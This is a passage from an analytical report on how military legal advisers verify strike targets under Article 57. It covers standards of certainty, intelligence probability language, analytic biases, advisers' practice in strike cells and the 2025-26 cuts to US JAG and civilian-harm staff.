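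Lawyers differ over what the American phrase "good faith" requires. Some take it to mean only honesty, while others would say that a commander who refuses to look at inconvenient evidence is not acting in good faith. The phrase matters less where Article 57 applies, because "everything feasible" sets an objective test of conduct. A commander who honestly believes an analyst may still breach the duty to verify by failing to use an available drone to check the assessment.

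The tests also serve different purposes. The Rendulic tribunal was deciding whether to convict a man of a crime, and criminal courts have good reason to require a guilty mind. State responsibility is a separate matter, and lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches the ban on attacking civilian objects when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. On one view, the ban covers only attacks directed at something the attacker knew or should have known was civilian. On the stricter view, bombing the shop breached the ban because the shop was a civilian object, whatever the attacker believed. The first view fits better with rules that expressly allow for uncertainty, but under it the shopkeeper's family could not complain of a violation.

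### How certain must an attacker be?

US forces commonly ask for "positive identification", which they define as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is legitimate. Schmitt and Schauss warn that the phrase suggests a fixed legal threshold where none exists. Rules of engagement can also be stricter than the law. For example, a 2013 US policy required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones. An adviser has to know whether a standard comes from the law or from the rules of engagement, because a strike can be lawful and still violate the commander's orders.

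Scholars have tried to be more exact. In earlier work that Schmitt and Schauss summarise, Corn borrows from the American constitutional law of searches, in which police need stronger evidence for greater intrusions. His thresholds for targeting rise in four steps:

- Reasonable suspicion is enough for obvious military targets, such as enemy tanks in a conventional war.
- Something like probable cause is necessary for objects that civilians normally use.
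- For civilians believed to be taking a direct part in hostilities, the evidence must make it more likely than not that they are.
- Unconventional targets far from active fighting call for something close to clear and convincing proof.

The furniture store would fall on the second step. Corn's scheme is simple enough for a lawyer to teach and a commander to remember. Its weakness is that nobody has worked out what probable cause means for a suspected command post, as American judges have spent decades doing for car boots and flats.

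The legal scholar Adil Haque argues on moral grounds that no attack on a person is permissible without a "reasonable belief" that the person is a lawful target. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming any belief at all. The required certainty rises above this minimum as the danger of holding fire decreases. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they seem about to attack a much larger group, a reasonable belief that they are insurgents is enough to justify shooting. If they threaten nobody at the moment, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. Haque defends these standards by arguing that mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one.

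Schmitt and Schauss, one an academic and the other a serving US Army lawyer, reject a fixed threshold. In their view, the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express the idea as an inequality, and an attack is lawful when

VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH.

VDE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and PDE is the probability of achieving it. VUH is the weight given to the unintended harm if the target turns out to be civilian, and PUH is the probability of that harm. PDE is the product of the probability that the identification is right, the probability that the weapon does the intended damage, and how closely that damage is linked to the wanted effect. PUH is the probability that the identification is wrong multiplied by the probability that the weapon does its damage.

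Some invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose disrupting the brigade's command is worth 10 and the harm of bombing an ordinary shop is 6. The staff are 70% sure of the identification, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying the building, and the link between destruction and disruption is 0.8. The left side is 10 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 5.0. The right side is 6 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 1.6, so the attack passes. If the building were only a store of spare radios, worth 2 instead of 10, the left side would fall to about 1.0 and the attack would fail on the same evidence.

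According to the paper, nobody can really measure these values, and commanders should not use the formula as a calculator. The formula still exposes a problem with the paper's position. If the value of the brigade's headquarters rises to 12 and confidence in the identification falls to 40%, the left side is about 3.5 and the right about 3.2. The formula then permits the attack although the building is more likely to be a shop than a headquarters. That is very hard to reconcile with a presumption that a normally civilian building is civilian in case of doubt.

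The best support for their view is the ICRC's statement that the acceptable level of doubt depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision might do to the attacking forces or to protected people. But the ICRC's factors concern the consequences of error, and a target's value matters only so far as sparing the target endangers someone. Haque's approach fits the treaty better because it lets the required certainty vary but never fall below a minimum, though it was designed for people and needs adapting for buildings.

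For an adviser, these three theories differ less in practice than they appear to. All reject attacks based on speculation, and all make the answer depend on what the staff know and how much time they have. None gives a percentage that a lawyer could compare with the probability words in an intelligence report.

### Is the adviser one of "those who plan or decide"?

Article 57 does not mention lawyers. The adviser does not decide on the attack, so the question turns on the word "plan".

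The case for including advisers starts with the treaty's application to people who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, which means the duty cannot fall on the commander alone. Under Britain's manual, the duty applies to anyone with discretion over how the attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief and their planning staffs to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. A Swiss reservation, withdrawn in 2005, confined the duties in Article 57(2) to commanders of a battalion or larger unit, which suggests that the Swiss thought the ordinary wording went further.

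Legal advisers often do work that resembles planning. They sit on the boards that clear targets, and they suggest smaller weapons or a later hour for an attack. An adviser who makes approval conditional on fresh drone footage has helped to plan the attack. Quéguiner assigns responsibility at every stage of decision-making. Intelligence services answer for unreliable information, and planners and commanders answer for wrong decisions they reach through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. He does not discuss lawyers, but it would be odd if they alone had no share in the duty to verify, given their legal training.

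The opposite reading rests on the structure of the Protocol. Article 82 gives legal advisers the job of advising commanders on how to apply the law, while Article 57 gives the job of verifying to others. A lawyer cannot order a reconnaissance flight, usually has no training in imagery and has no power to stop the strike, so a legal duty to do everything feasible would require little of them. Extending the duty to lawyers might also make commanders feel less responsible, since they could assume that the lawyer had done the checking.

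The second reading is stronger for an adviser who only gives an opinion. The first becomes plausible when the adviser shapes the attack, for example by choosing between two times or setting the conditions for release. The answer then depends on what the person did in the particular operation, not on the title "legal adviser".

Even on the narrow reading, the adviser cannot ignore verification. Article 57 requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify the target, and the adviser's job is to tell the commander what the law requires. An opinion that the store is a lawful target if it is a headquarters addresses distinction but not this duty. The adviser also has to find out what the staff have done to check the building and what more they could do in the time available. These are questions of fact, but whether the checks amount to "everything feasible" is a legal question. An adviser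 can therefore rely on the analyst to identify an aerial and still judge whether the building has been checked recently enough.

The adviser also has a simpler reason to speak, which is that the commander may not know the newest image is eleven days old. Mentioning it takes one sentence, and once the commander has heard it, it is part of the information used to judge whether the decision was lawful.

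### A correct opinion and an unlawful attack

An adviser's opinion concerns the facts in the packet, but the legality of the attack also depends on what the attackers did to establish those facts. An attack can therefore be unlawful in several ways even when the adviser's opinion is correct. In each of the following versions of the furniture store strike, the adviser has correctly said that a brigade headquarters is a lawful target and that the expected civilian deaths are not excessive.

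In the first case, the brigade has left, but no sensor recorded its departure. The staff check every source they can reach, and drone footage shows vans arriving after dark, as before, but the vans now belong to the shop. The attack destroys a civilian building, but the commander has met the duty to verify, and on the more widely held view of mistakes the attack was lawful.

In the second case, a drone was available all afternoon, but nobody sent it. One pass in daylight would have shown customers carrying out chairs. The adviser's reasoning about headquarters is as sound as before, but the attack breaches Article 57, however sincere the commander was, because the attackers skipped a feasible check.

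In the third version, an intelligence agency received a reliable report that the brigade had left but failed to pass it on, even when the targeting staff asked directly. The commander and the adviser may both have acted reasonably, but the state can still be responsible because the agency is one of its organs and had the information. Quéguiner's chain of responsibility allows for fault at the first link, here the agency, even if nobody further along was careless.

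In the last version, the staff skip every check, but the brigade happens to be there and no civilians are harmed. The staff have attacked a real military objective, but they have still failed to verify it. Nobody is likely to investigate such a strike, so a command can keep skipping the same checks until it hits a civilian site such as a shop.

An outsider looking at the rubble could not tell the three versions apart without knowing which sensors were free, who asked what, and which reports reached whom, and most of that information is secret. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law is ill-suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. A legal opinion in the file does not provide that clarity either, unless it records what the adviser knew about the verification.

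## What does an intelligence assessment tell a lawyer, and what does it leave out?

An intelligence assessment gives a legal adviser an analyst's conclusion about what a target is. A full assessment also covers the evidence, its age, other possible explanations for it, and how likely the conclusion is to be right. An adviser needs all of this to judge whether the staff have done everything feasible to verify the target, but the targeting packet may contain little beyond the conclusion.

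Scholars have written a great deal about how certain an attacker must be but much less about how anyone becomes that certain, as Voss (2025) points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). Loren Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve and former visiting law professor, argues that some civilian deaths happen because people misunderstand the intelligence they have or how sure the analysts are of it.

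### What each kind of source can show

Imagery (photographs, radar pictures and video) shows what a sensor could see at a particular time. In the furniture store example, it can't show who is inside. Voss warns that an analyst with a poor picture may be unable to tell a missile support vehicle from a large civilian van. Video adds movement but has a narrow field of view, so a drone crew watching the front door may miss a family arriving at the back.

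Signals intelligence comes from intercepting transmissions. Unlike a photograph, an intercepted conversation can reveal plans, but only as the speaker understands them. An officer who says on the radio that headquarters is at the furniture store may not have heard that the headquarters has moved. Analysts can also locate and identify equipment by its radar and other electronic emissions. They might detect a military transmitter on the store's roof without learning whether a brigade staff or a single signaller works below it.

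A human source, such as a town resident, may be able to describe the inside of the building. But the informant could be guessing, repeating gossip or trying to get a rival's shop bombed, so analysts have to judge their credibility. Open-source intelligence draws on public material such as news reports and social media. It might reveal that the store has advertised a sale or, in Voss's example, that people hand out food aid nearby on a certain day of the week. But enemies plant false material for analysts to find.

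Analysts combine these sources because one can show what another misses. A signal that may come from a military radar might prompt them to photograph the site, and the photograph might show a block of flats next door. An adviser can also learn from the mix of sources in a packet. If all the evidence about the store comes from satellites and drones, nobody has reported from inside it.

### Likelihood and confidence

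The US intelligence agencies share a set of rules for analysis, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms, each with fixed ranges:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
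| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Voss thinks some of these ranges may surprise commanders. "Likely" starts at 55%, so a building that is "likely" a command post may have a 45% chance of being something else.

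Likelihood is the chance that a judgment is true. Confidence is how good a basis the analyst has for the judgment, given the amount and quality of the evidence and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Suppose one informant with a fair record says the brigade is in the store. The analyst might put the likelihood at 70% but have low confidence, because the figure depends on one person. After a week of video, intercepts and conversations with other residents, the analyst might still say 70%, now with high confidence. One more drone flight could easily have changed the low-confidence figure to 20% or 95%, but would probably barely change the high-confidence one. Low confidence therefore suggests that another check may be worth making, which is directly relevant to the duty to verify.

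In a briefing, "high confidence" can sound like "very probable", but an analyst can be highly confident that the odds are even. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An adviser who sees only "high confidence" should ask for the likelihood too.

Presidents have trouble with this too. In spring 2011, estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that Barack Obama called the discussion confusing, even misleading. They argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single, clearer estimate. That would help a lawyer, but the lawyer would still have to ask how easily new evidence could change the number.

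ODNI's rules were a response to an earlier failure. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required evaluations of whether analysts were expressing uncertainty properly, and ODNI issued the first version of the directive in 2007.

Analysts do not always follow the rules. Congress has since ordered annual training in them, and Voss suggests this was presumably because analysts were applying them poorly. A former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of them used the official scale. Analysts often just wrote "likely" or "unlikely". An adviser therefore can't assume that "likely" in a packet means 55–80%.

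### When "likely" sounds like "reasonably certain"

People disagree widely about what words for probability mean. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Richards Heuer wrote for CIA analysts about research on human judgment. One chapter, *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, describes an experiment in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to such expressions. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most of the others. In another case, an analyst wrote in an article that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week", meaning a chance of about 30%. A colleague who had helped prepare the article thought it meant about 80%.

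In an older and more reassuring CIA survey, analysts most often took "probably" to mean a 75% chance, and policy staff most often took it to mean 70%. But even if typical readers agree, the lawyer reviewing a strike may still read the word differently from the analyst who wrote it.

Commanders and lawyers also use the term "reasonably certain", which is not on ODNI's scale and has no fixed percentage in law. Voss finds that intelligence staff and decision-makers seldom discuss how an analyst's judgment becomes reasonable certainty. In a single conversation, an analyst may say "likely", meaning 60%, and an operations officer who needs a yes or no may tell the commander that the staff are reasonably certain. Before the US drone strike that mistakenly killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the officer with authority to approve it heard that the strike team was "beyond reasonably certain"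 about the vehicle.

In August 2022, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* ordered the Joint Staff to standardise the terms for certainty across operations and intelligence doctrine. Public documents do not make clear whether the Joint Staff has done so. Meanwhile, an adviser can ask the analyst to express certainty as a rough percentage.

### Three probable judgments can make an even chance

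The conclusion that a brigade has its command post in the furniture store combines several smaller judgments. Suppose there are three:

- Enemy soldiers have been using the building.
- Those soldiers are the brigade's headquarters staff, not a few signallers running a radio relay.
- The soldiers have not left since.

Suppose also that each judgment has an 80% chance of being true, and that they are independent, so an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely. The store is a command post tonight only if all three are true, and the chance of that is

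0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%.

The summary line in the packet reads "assessed command post". "Assessed" shows that this is a judgment, but the lawyer can't tell from it whether the analyst would put the probability at 51% or 95%. On ODNI's scale, 51% is a "roughly even chance", and 80% is the boundary between "likely" and "very likely".

Most people do not multiply probabilities by instinct. Heuer explains that they often treat one of the judgments as settled, or take a rough average, which here would be 80%. Extra detail can mislead them further. If the analyst adds an 80% chance that the brigade's commander sleeps in the building, the account becomes more vivid, but the probability that all of it is true falls to 41%.

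Separating the judgments also helps the lawyer apply the law. There is about a 13% chance that soldiers are there but only run a radio relay. In that case the building would still be a military objective, but destroying it would bring a smaller advantage, which might not justify two civilian deaths. There is a 36% chance that no soldiers are there and the bomb would hit an ordinary shop. If new drone footage showed soldiers going in and staying, the risk of hitting a shop would almost disappear and the chance of a command post would rise to 80%.

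Real judgments are seldom independent, and separate pieces of evidence for the same judgment can strengthen it. The adviser doesn't need an exact probability. A conclusion can't be more probable than the weakest judgment it depends on, so it is useful to ask the analyst which judgment is weakest.

A related mistake is to ignore how common something is. Heuer describes a US pilot in the Vietnam War who identifies an attacking fighter as Cambodian. In tests, the pilot identifies fighters correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. In 100 encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian fighters and wrongly label 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones as Cambodian. Only 12 of the 29 "Cambodian" reports, or 41%, would be right. Similarly, an analyst who is good at recognising headquarters will still produce false alarms in a town with hundreds of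 aerials and one headquarters.

### Old evidence and repeated evidence

A packet finished yesterday may rest on much older evidence. ODNI says analysts should describe factors that affect a source's quality, including the age of the information. If a headquarters has a 5% chance of moving on any given day, the chance that it is still in place eleven days after the newest image is about 57% (0.95^11). Voss expects this problem in large wars, where forces will identify many targets from intelligence gathered well before the attack.

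Several reports may also come from one person. A resident might tell a local militia that the brigade is in the store, repeat it to an allied intelligence service and post it online. The packet could then list a militia report, an allied report and a social media post that all agree. Three independent witnesses who are each wrong one time in five will all be wrong only one time in 125, but one such witness quoted three times is still wrong one time in five. Heuer warns that reports which agree because they overlap may be no more informative than a single report.

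Reports from outsiders are especially hard to check. Voss cites a study of the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria, by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. RAND judged that the United States' local partners were probably worse at gathering intelligence than US forces, which left the Americans open to error and manipulation.

### What analysts look for, and what they miss

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek support for a first guess and avoid evidence against it. An analyst who already believes that the store is a headquarters may see every van as a staff car. Heuer's remedy is to list the possible explanations and look for evidence that is inconsistent with them. Vans arriving after dark fit a headquarters, but they also fit a shop that takes deliveries at night because the roads are dangerous by day. Customers carrying out chairs would be much harder to explain if the store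 were a headquarters. A packet can list a lot of evidence for a headquarters that fits a shop equally well.

Heuer reports that people in experiments still show biases after being told about them and asked to avoid them. The Department of Defense's 2022 plan therefore called for "red teams", independent groups that challenge the staff's thinking, as well as training. A lawyer who reads the words "command post" before looking at the photographs will also tend to see them that way. To reduce this risk, the lawyer could look at the evidence before reading the conclusion. Heuer similarly recommends starting afresh to avoid being swayed by earlier estimates, though he knew of no experiment showing that this works.

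People also underestimate what is missing. In an experiment Heuer describes, researchers showed experienced mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. For one group, they left out three of the seven main branches. Those mechanics should have counted all the missing cases under "other problems", but they increased that category by only half as much as needed. An adviser reading a packet may likewise not notice that nobody has looked behind the store.

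Heuer advises analysts who write that there is "no evidence" of something to ask whether they would expect to see evidence if the thing were there. "No civilians observed" means a lot after three days of clear video but very little after ten minutes of observation at midnight.

Assessments often have gaps about civilians because intelligence staff collect relatively little on them. They collect according to the commander's priorities, which Voss says rarely include civilian objects. The Department of Defense admitted in its 2022 plan that targeting staff had historically put fewer resources into understanding effects on civilian surroundings than effects on the enemy. It asked for two full-time posts at each of nine commands to start new teams for this work. According to the RAND study, earlier US operations in Raqqa had focused on terrorist leaders and had not built an understanding of civilian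 life there.

When nobody has counted the people in the apartment block beside the store, specialists may estimate the number from population density tables, which give typical figures for particular activities. "Up to two civilians" could therefore be an average, and the adviser should find out whether anyone has watched the block. The standard US method for estimating collateral damage covers only direct effects near the target. If bombing a power plant would foreseeably kill patients in a hospital that depends on it, those deaths count in the proportionality judgment under the US law of war manual. A lawyer who relies on the standard estimate alone will weigh too few deaths in such a case.

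### What disappears in the packet

ODNI expects analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and to explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. They should also discuss plausible alternatives and point out significant disagreements between agencies. In a full paragraph on the furniture store, an analyst might explain that there is a roughly even chance of a command post, that the newest image is eleven days old, that one intercept links the soldiers to the brigade, and that the soldiers may only be running a radio relay. In the packet, this becomes "assessed command post".

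Other staff then build on the short version and may treat it as fact. In 2004, a US Senate committee used the term "layering" for a similar fault in intelligence work on Iraq's weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported in *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* that agencies had built new assessments on old ones without carrying forward the uncertainty.

People who read only the summary of an assessment can miss doubts that the full text explains. John McLaughlin, then a senior CIA official, admitted that the summary of the Iraq estimate didn't have enough caveats. In remarks that PBS broadcast, he said the full document explained the uncertainties and dissents much better, but some readers apparently hadn't looked at it.

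Staff have to condense assessments because a commander with dozens of targets can't read everything. Voss notes that a US target file should document its sources before validation, so an adviser can often trace a line in the summary back to the evidence. A phone call may be quicker. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief writes that the best intelligence work is often an email or a call to the person who needs the answer.

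### Which checks a lawyer can make

Voss lists five good practices for verifying a target. A lawyer without intelligence training can help with all of them, but to different degrees.

| Voss's practice | What the lawyer can do | What needs an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence, particularly of a different kind | Notice that all the evidence is of one kind and ask for another | Choosing a sensor and interpreting the result |
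| Review the confidence level and the accuracy of the intelligence | Ask for the likelihood, the confidence level and the reasons for both | Re-examining an image or intercept |
| Work out what else the target could be, then look for evidence for or against that | Suggest ordinary civilian explanations | Knowing which evidence would separate them |
| Compare the target with no-strike lists and other information on civilian objects | Search the lists, maps and public sources | Confirming that the entries are correct |
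| Review approved targets at intervals and when circumstances change | Check the dates and ask what has changed | Judging what a change on the ground means |

Checking dates and lists takes the least expertise. Suggesting other explanations takes only a little more, and a lawyer may do it better than an analyst who has spent a week trying to prove that the store is a headquarters. For example, a lawyer who has run a small business might recognise activity at night as a delivery.

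The lawyer is least equipped to reassess the intelligence itself. An analyst who has studied enemy brigades for years may recognise a headquarters from an arrangement of aerials that means nothing to a lawyer. If the analyst is 80% confident, the lawyer can ask why, but has no basis for lowering the figure to 60%.

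## How do legal advisers handle doubtful facts in practice?

Legal advisers who have described their work say they question intelligence, usually by asking the analyst to explain it. How far they go depends on the time available, the commander's attitude and whether they were present when the staff built the case for the strike. Most of the evidence is lawyers' own accounts, because records of what an adviser asked before a particular strike are rarely public.

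### Questions from a strike cell

Todd Huntley, a former US Navy judge advocate, advised special operations task forces between 2006 and 2016 in Central Command's region, which includes the Middle East and Afghanistan. He did part of that work in a strike cell, an operations room where intelligence, weapons and legal staff work around the clock. Most of the strikes were dynamic, and the staff sometimes had only minutes between finding a target and attacking it.

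In *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, Huntley (2022) describes working with analysts to make sure the intelligence showed, to a reasonable certainty, that an object had a military use or that a person belonged to the enemy force. He asked how recently the intelligence had been collected and what connected the person or object to the enemy. The work could also include assessing a source's reliability. In his experience, it often took "nothing more than asking questions".

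He also asked analysts to explain why they thought a target was lawful and to give "specific and articulable facts". Their answers either confirmed the analysis or exposed a gap in it. In the furniture store example, an analyst would need to offer something like "On Tuesday we intercepted the brigade's operations officer calling from this block", rather than "we assess it as a command post". The lawyer could then ask how precisely the intercept located the caller.

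American courts use the same phrase for what police need to stop someone on suspicion, which is well short of certainty. An analyst can therefore meet Huntley's request and still have a weak case. The vans arriving at the furniture store after dark are a specific fact, but they fit a shop just as well as they fit a headquarters.

Huntley did not think a lawyer should replace an expert's opinion with their own. He writes that the judge advocate is not the expert on intelligence, weapons or collateral damage, but has to understand all three well enough to give informed advice. In practice, he made the analyst give reasons instead of simply deferring, but left the analyst to judge what the evidence meant.

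He asked similar questions about the weapon, such as whether another choice would achieve the commander's aim with less harm to civilians. The answers depended on what information the staff had already collected. If nobody had studied how civilians moved around the area, the collateral damage estimate could not take it into account, and there was seldom time to find out. Asking who walks past the furniture store at eight in the evening achieves little if nobody in the strike cell knows. The standard estimate also isn't designed to cover people who pass through unexpectedly or secondary explosions, such as stored ammunition going off.

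Huntley published his account six years after the period it covers, partly to explain the process to readers who had seen press reports of civilian deaths. The account is good evidence of how one experienced adviser worked. But he describes the value of his questions in general terms, so readers cannot tell how many wrong identifications those questions caught or missed.

### What advisers told researchers

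Craig Jones interviewed a wider group of military lawyers, mainly from US and Israeli forces. He recalls meeting them over several years in the Middle East, Europe and North America. His book on the research came out in 2020.

According to Jones's Lieber Institute article, the lawyers said they were "fact happy" about planned targets, meaning that they trusted the intelligence. But when they discussed dynamic targets, they often acknowledged serious gaps in the intelligence and in their own understanding of what was happening.

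Legal advisers' trust in the intelligence on planned targets may be justified, since analysts have often had weeks to work on those targets, but it also makes deference easy. Advisers at the air operations centre in Qatar compared the routine to "groundhog day", and a lawyer who has read hundreds of reliable target packets has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, even if the commander skipped vetting. The interviews show how confident the lawyers felt, but not whether the intelligence was right.

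Laura Dickinson, an American law professor, studied what allows lawyers serving alongside troops to influence decisions on the battlefield. Dickinson (2009) used theories of how organisations work to interpret personal interviews. Military lawyers appeared most likely to be effective, and to encourage compliance with the law, when the military's structure and culture had certain features. On this view, a bold lawyer in a badly organised headquarters may achieve less than an ordinary one in a headquarters where people expect legal questions. Her study concerns compliance with international law in general, so it supports this conclusion about targeting only indirectly.

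Jones's research concentrates on the United States and Israel, though British, Australian and Dutch forces also consult lawyers about strikes. His findings may not apply to a smaller force that conducts fewer strikes, or to one whose lawyers answer to a different chain of command.

### How much time there is

Some of Jones's interviewees described waking to a pager or telephone at night and making split-second decisions with limited information. Jones writes that one described being "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death". In these conditions, commanders want the conclusion first, and a lawyer who starts by listing doubts may lose their attention.

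Which questions are worth asking also depends on the time available. If an adviser asks about the newest image of the furniture store, an hour may be enough to get a newer one, but two minutes is only enough to learn how old the existing image is. That age is still worth telling the commander.

A Human Rights Watch investigation cited in Jones's Lieber Institute article found that time-sensitive operations tend to kill more civilians than planned ones. Rushed legal advice may contribute, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect. Huntley points out that planned targets are often obvious military objects such as bases and tanks, while dynamic targets are often hard to identify, especially in cities. In dynamic strikes, the commander also has to use whatever sensors and weapons are immediately available. Mistakes would probably be more common in these strikes even if lawyers were not rushed.

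### Who is in the room

Huntley insists that advisers attend the planning meetings and sit on the operations floor. A judge advocate who waits in an office for questions "has failed", he writes, because nobody can learn enough about an operation in the moments before a strike. A lawyer who attended Monday's meeting on the furniture store might remember that the case began with one intercept, a detail that may have disappeared from the packet by Thursday.

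James Baker, who was the National Security Council's legal adviser and later a chief judge of the highest US military appeals court, said in October 2025 that a meeting without a lawyer is a meeting without the law, because other officials carry on without one. He was speaking at an event at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank (CNAS, *Transcript of Judge Advocates General*, 2025).

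Jones found that lawyers missed decisions both by accident and by design. An adviser might be at the gym when a difficult decision came up, or have several operations to cover at once. Some commanders kept a lawyer beside them at all hours, while others preferred one reachable by pager. In his Lieber Institute article, Jones explains that many advisers told him their involvement depended partly on their own initiative. They introduced themselves to specialists, requested more intelligence and asked to join meetings they had not been invited to.

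Someone also has to ask for the underlying intelligence, such as an original intercept, because a lawyer with a security clearance doesn't receive it automatically. Jones also expected there to be fewer human sources as the United States withdrew troops and relied more on air strikes. With fewer informants, an adviser may read everything in the file and still not learn who is inside a building.

Being present also carries a risk. Huntley notes that, according to several reports on civilian deaths, people fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions, and confirmation bias then makes the mistakes worse. A lawyer who has spent four days with the team watching the furniture store may come to share its belief that the brigade is there. A colleague who arrives later knows less but might ask the obvious question that the team has stopped asking, so a headquarters with enough lawyers could use both.

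### Rank and the commander's attitude

A legal adviser often works for the person whose plan they may need to question. Cohen (2025) argues in the University of Colorado Law Review that commanders have disproportionate influence over judge advocates' careers because commanders affect the lawyers' evaluations. He adds that commanders facing hard decisions in combat often want their lawyers to get them to "yes" no matter what, and he urges the Army to remove these conflicts. A captain who asks a colonel why the newest image is eleven days old may be questioning someone who can influence the captain's next promotion. This gives lawyers a reason to stay quiet, but it does not show how often they do.

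Many of the advisers Jones interviewed stressed the importance of "fitting in" with commanders and staff. This can help or hinder careful checking. An analyst may speak more openly about a weak source to a lawyer they like, but a lawyer who depends on goodwill may hesitate to risk losing it by asking an awkward question. One interviewee told Jones that legal advice should "maximise the space for the commander to make a decision". A lawyer who takes that to mean finding a way to approve each strike will see doubts about the facts as an obstacle.

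John Richardson, a retired admiral who once led the US Navy, said at the CNAS event that when he was in command, his judge advocate attended every morning meeting. He wanted advice thorough enough to let him choose where to take risks. He saw "a kernel of truth" in the complaint about excessive caution but said that it was the commander, not the lawyers, who exercised that caution. On this view, a lawyer who mentions the old image gives the commander, who can still strike tonight, the option of waiting for a drone.

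Baker told the same audience that judge advocates, trained to accomplish the mission, tend to work towards a yes. He encouraged those on his own staff to answer "yes, but" or "no, but" instead. For a strike, "yes, but" would mean approving it with conditions.

James McPherson, a former judge advocate general of the Navy, said at the CNAS event that he had been fortunate to work for admirals who understood what military lawyers did and included them in their decisions. His choice of words suggests that not every lawyer can count on this. The speakers strongly supported military lawyers, so their examples probably come from the better-run headquarters.

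### When troops call for help

A self-defence strike targets someone who is attacking US forces or has shown hostile intent towards them. Huntley treats it as a kind of dynamic strike with notably fewer restrictions. The staff often don't have to produce a formal collateral damage estimate, though a specially trained person on the ground may make a quicker, less rigorous one. The highest-ranking person there may have authority to call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. No lawyer is on the ground, but the operations centre coordinating the aircraft usually has one.

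The rules on proportionality and precautions still apply, but it is harder to ask questions when delay might get soldiers killed. Most of the answers have to come from the troops who want the strike. If they report taking fire from a furniture store, a lawyer many miles away can ask which window it came from, but may have no independent way to check.

Advisers and their critics disagree about how loosely US forces classified strikes as self-defence. According to the New York Times, some special operations personnel deliberately misdescribed strikes as self-defence to avoid the normal process. A former officer told the newspaper that one task force interpreted the rules broadly, and the article suggested that a car driving miles from friendly troops could be targeted.

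Huntley replies that, in his experience, targeting the car would have required more intelligence. He would have wanted to know whether an intercepted conversation showed that the occupants were fighters on their way to an attack, or whether the car had left a known bomb factory. He would also have asked whether anyone had tracked it carrying fighters to the front, and whether attackers had behaved this way before. Units may have worked differently, so his account does not refute the former officer's, but it shows how much a self-defence claim depends on someone asking what the hostile act was.

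Facts can also be hard to check when a strike is meant to defend a partner force, such as a local militia fighting alongside the United States. The secretary of defense or the president must first authorise this use of force. Several reports found that such strikes in Syria were especially risky for civilians, and in many cases the partner force had no Americans with it who could check its information. An adviser might then have only a militia's radio description to examine.

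### Changes in US forces since 2025

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Defense One's *Legal experts fear Trump admin is ignoring JAGs on cartel strikes* reports that he did so to clear "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Just Security's *Can We Do This?*, an essay highly critical of Hegseth, reports that he replaced the Army and Air Force lawyers with less experienced generals from the National Guard, and quotes his preference for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality".

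More departures followed, though not all were dismissals. At least 20 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders have left or lost their jobs under Hegseth, according to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*. Rutledge reports that Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he was retiring early "for personal reasons". Other officials saw his departure as part of a worrying pattern.

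Ioanes reports that the Senate has advanced a measure that would require an investigation into the transfer of roughly 600 military lawyers to civilian legal work. Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, puts the number in the dozens and reports that Republican lawmakers removed a proposed limit on the practice. Neither figure shows how many of these lawyers had been advising on strikes.

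The department, now called the Department of War, made deeper cuts to the staff working to prevent civilian deaths. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Two defence officials told Turse in 2026 that the centre was still that small. The centre scrapped a database of civilian harm and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The equivalent team at Central Command fell from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

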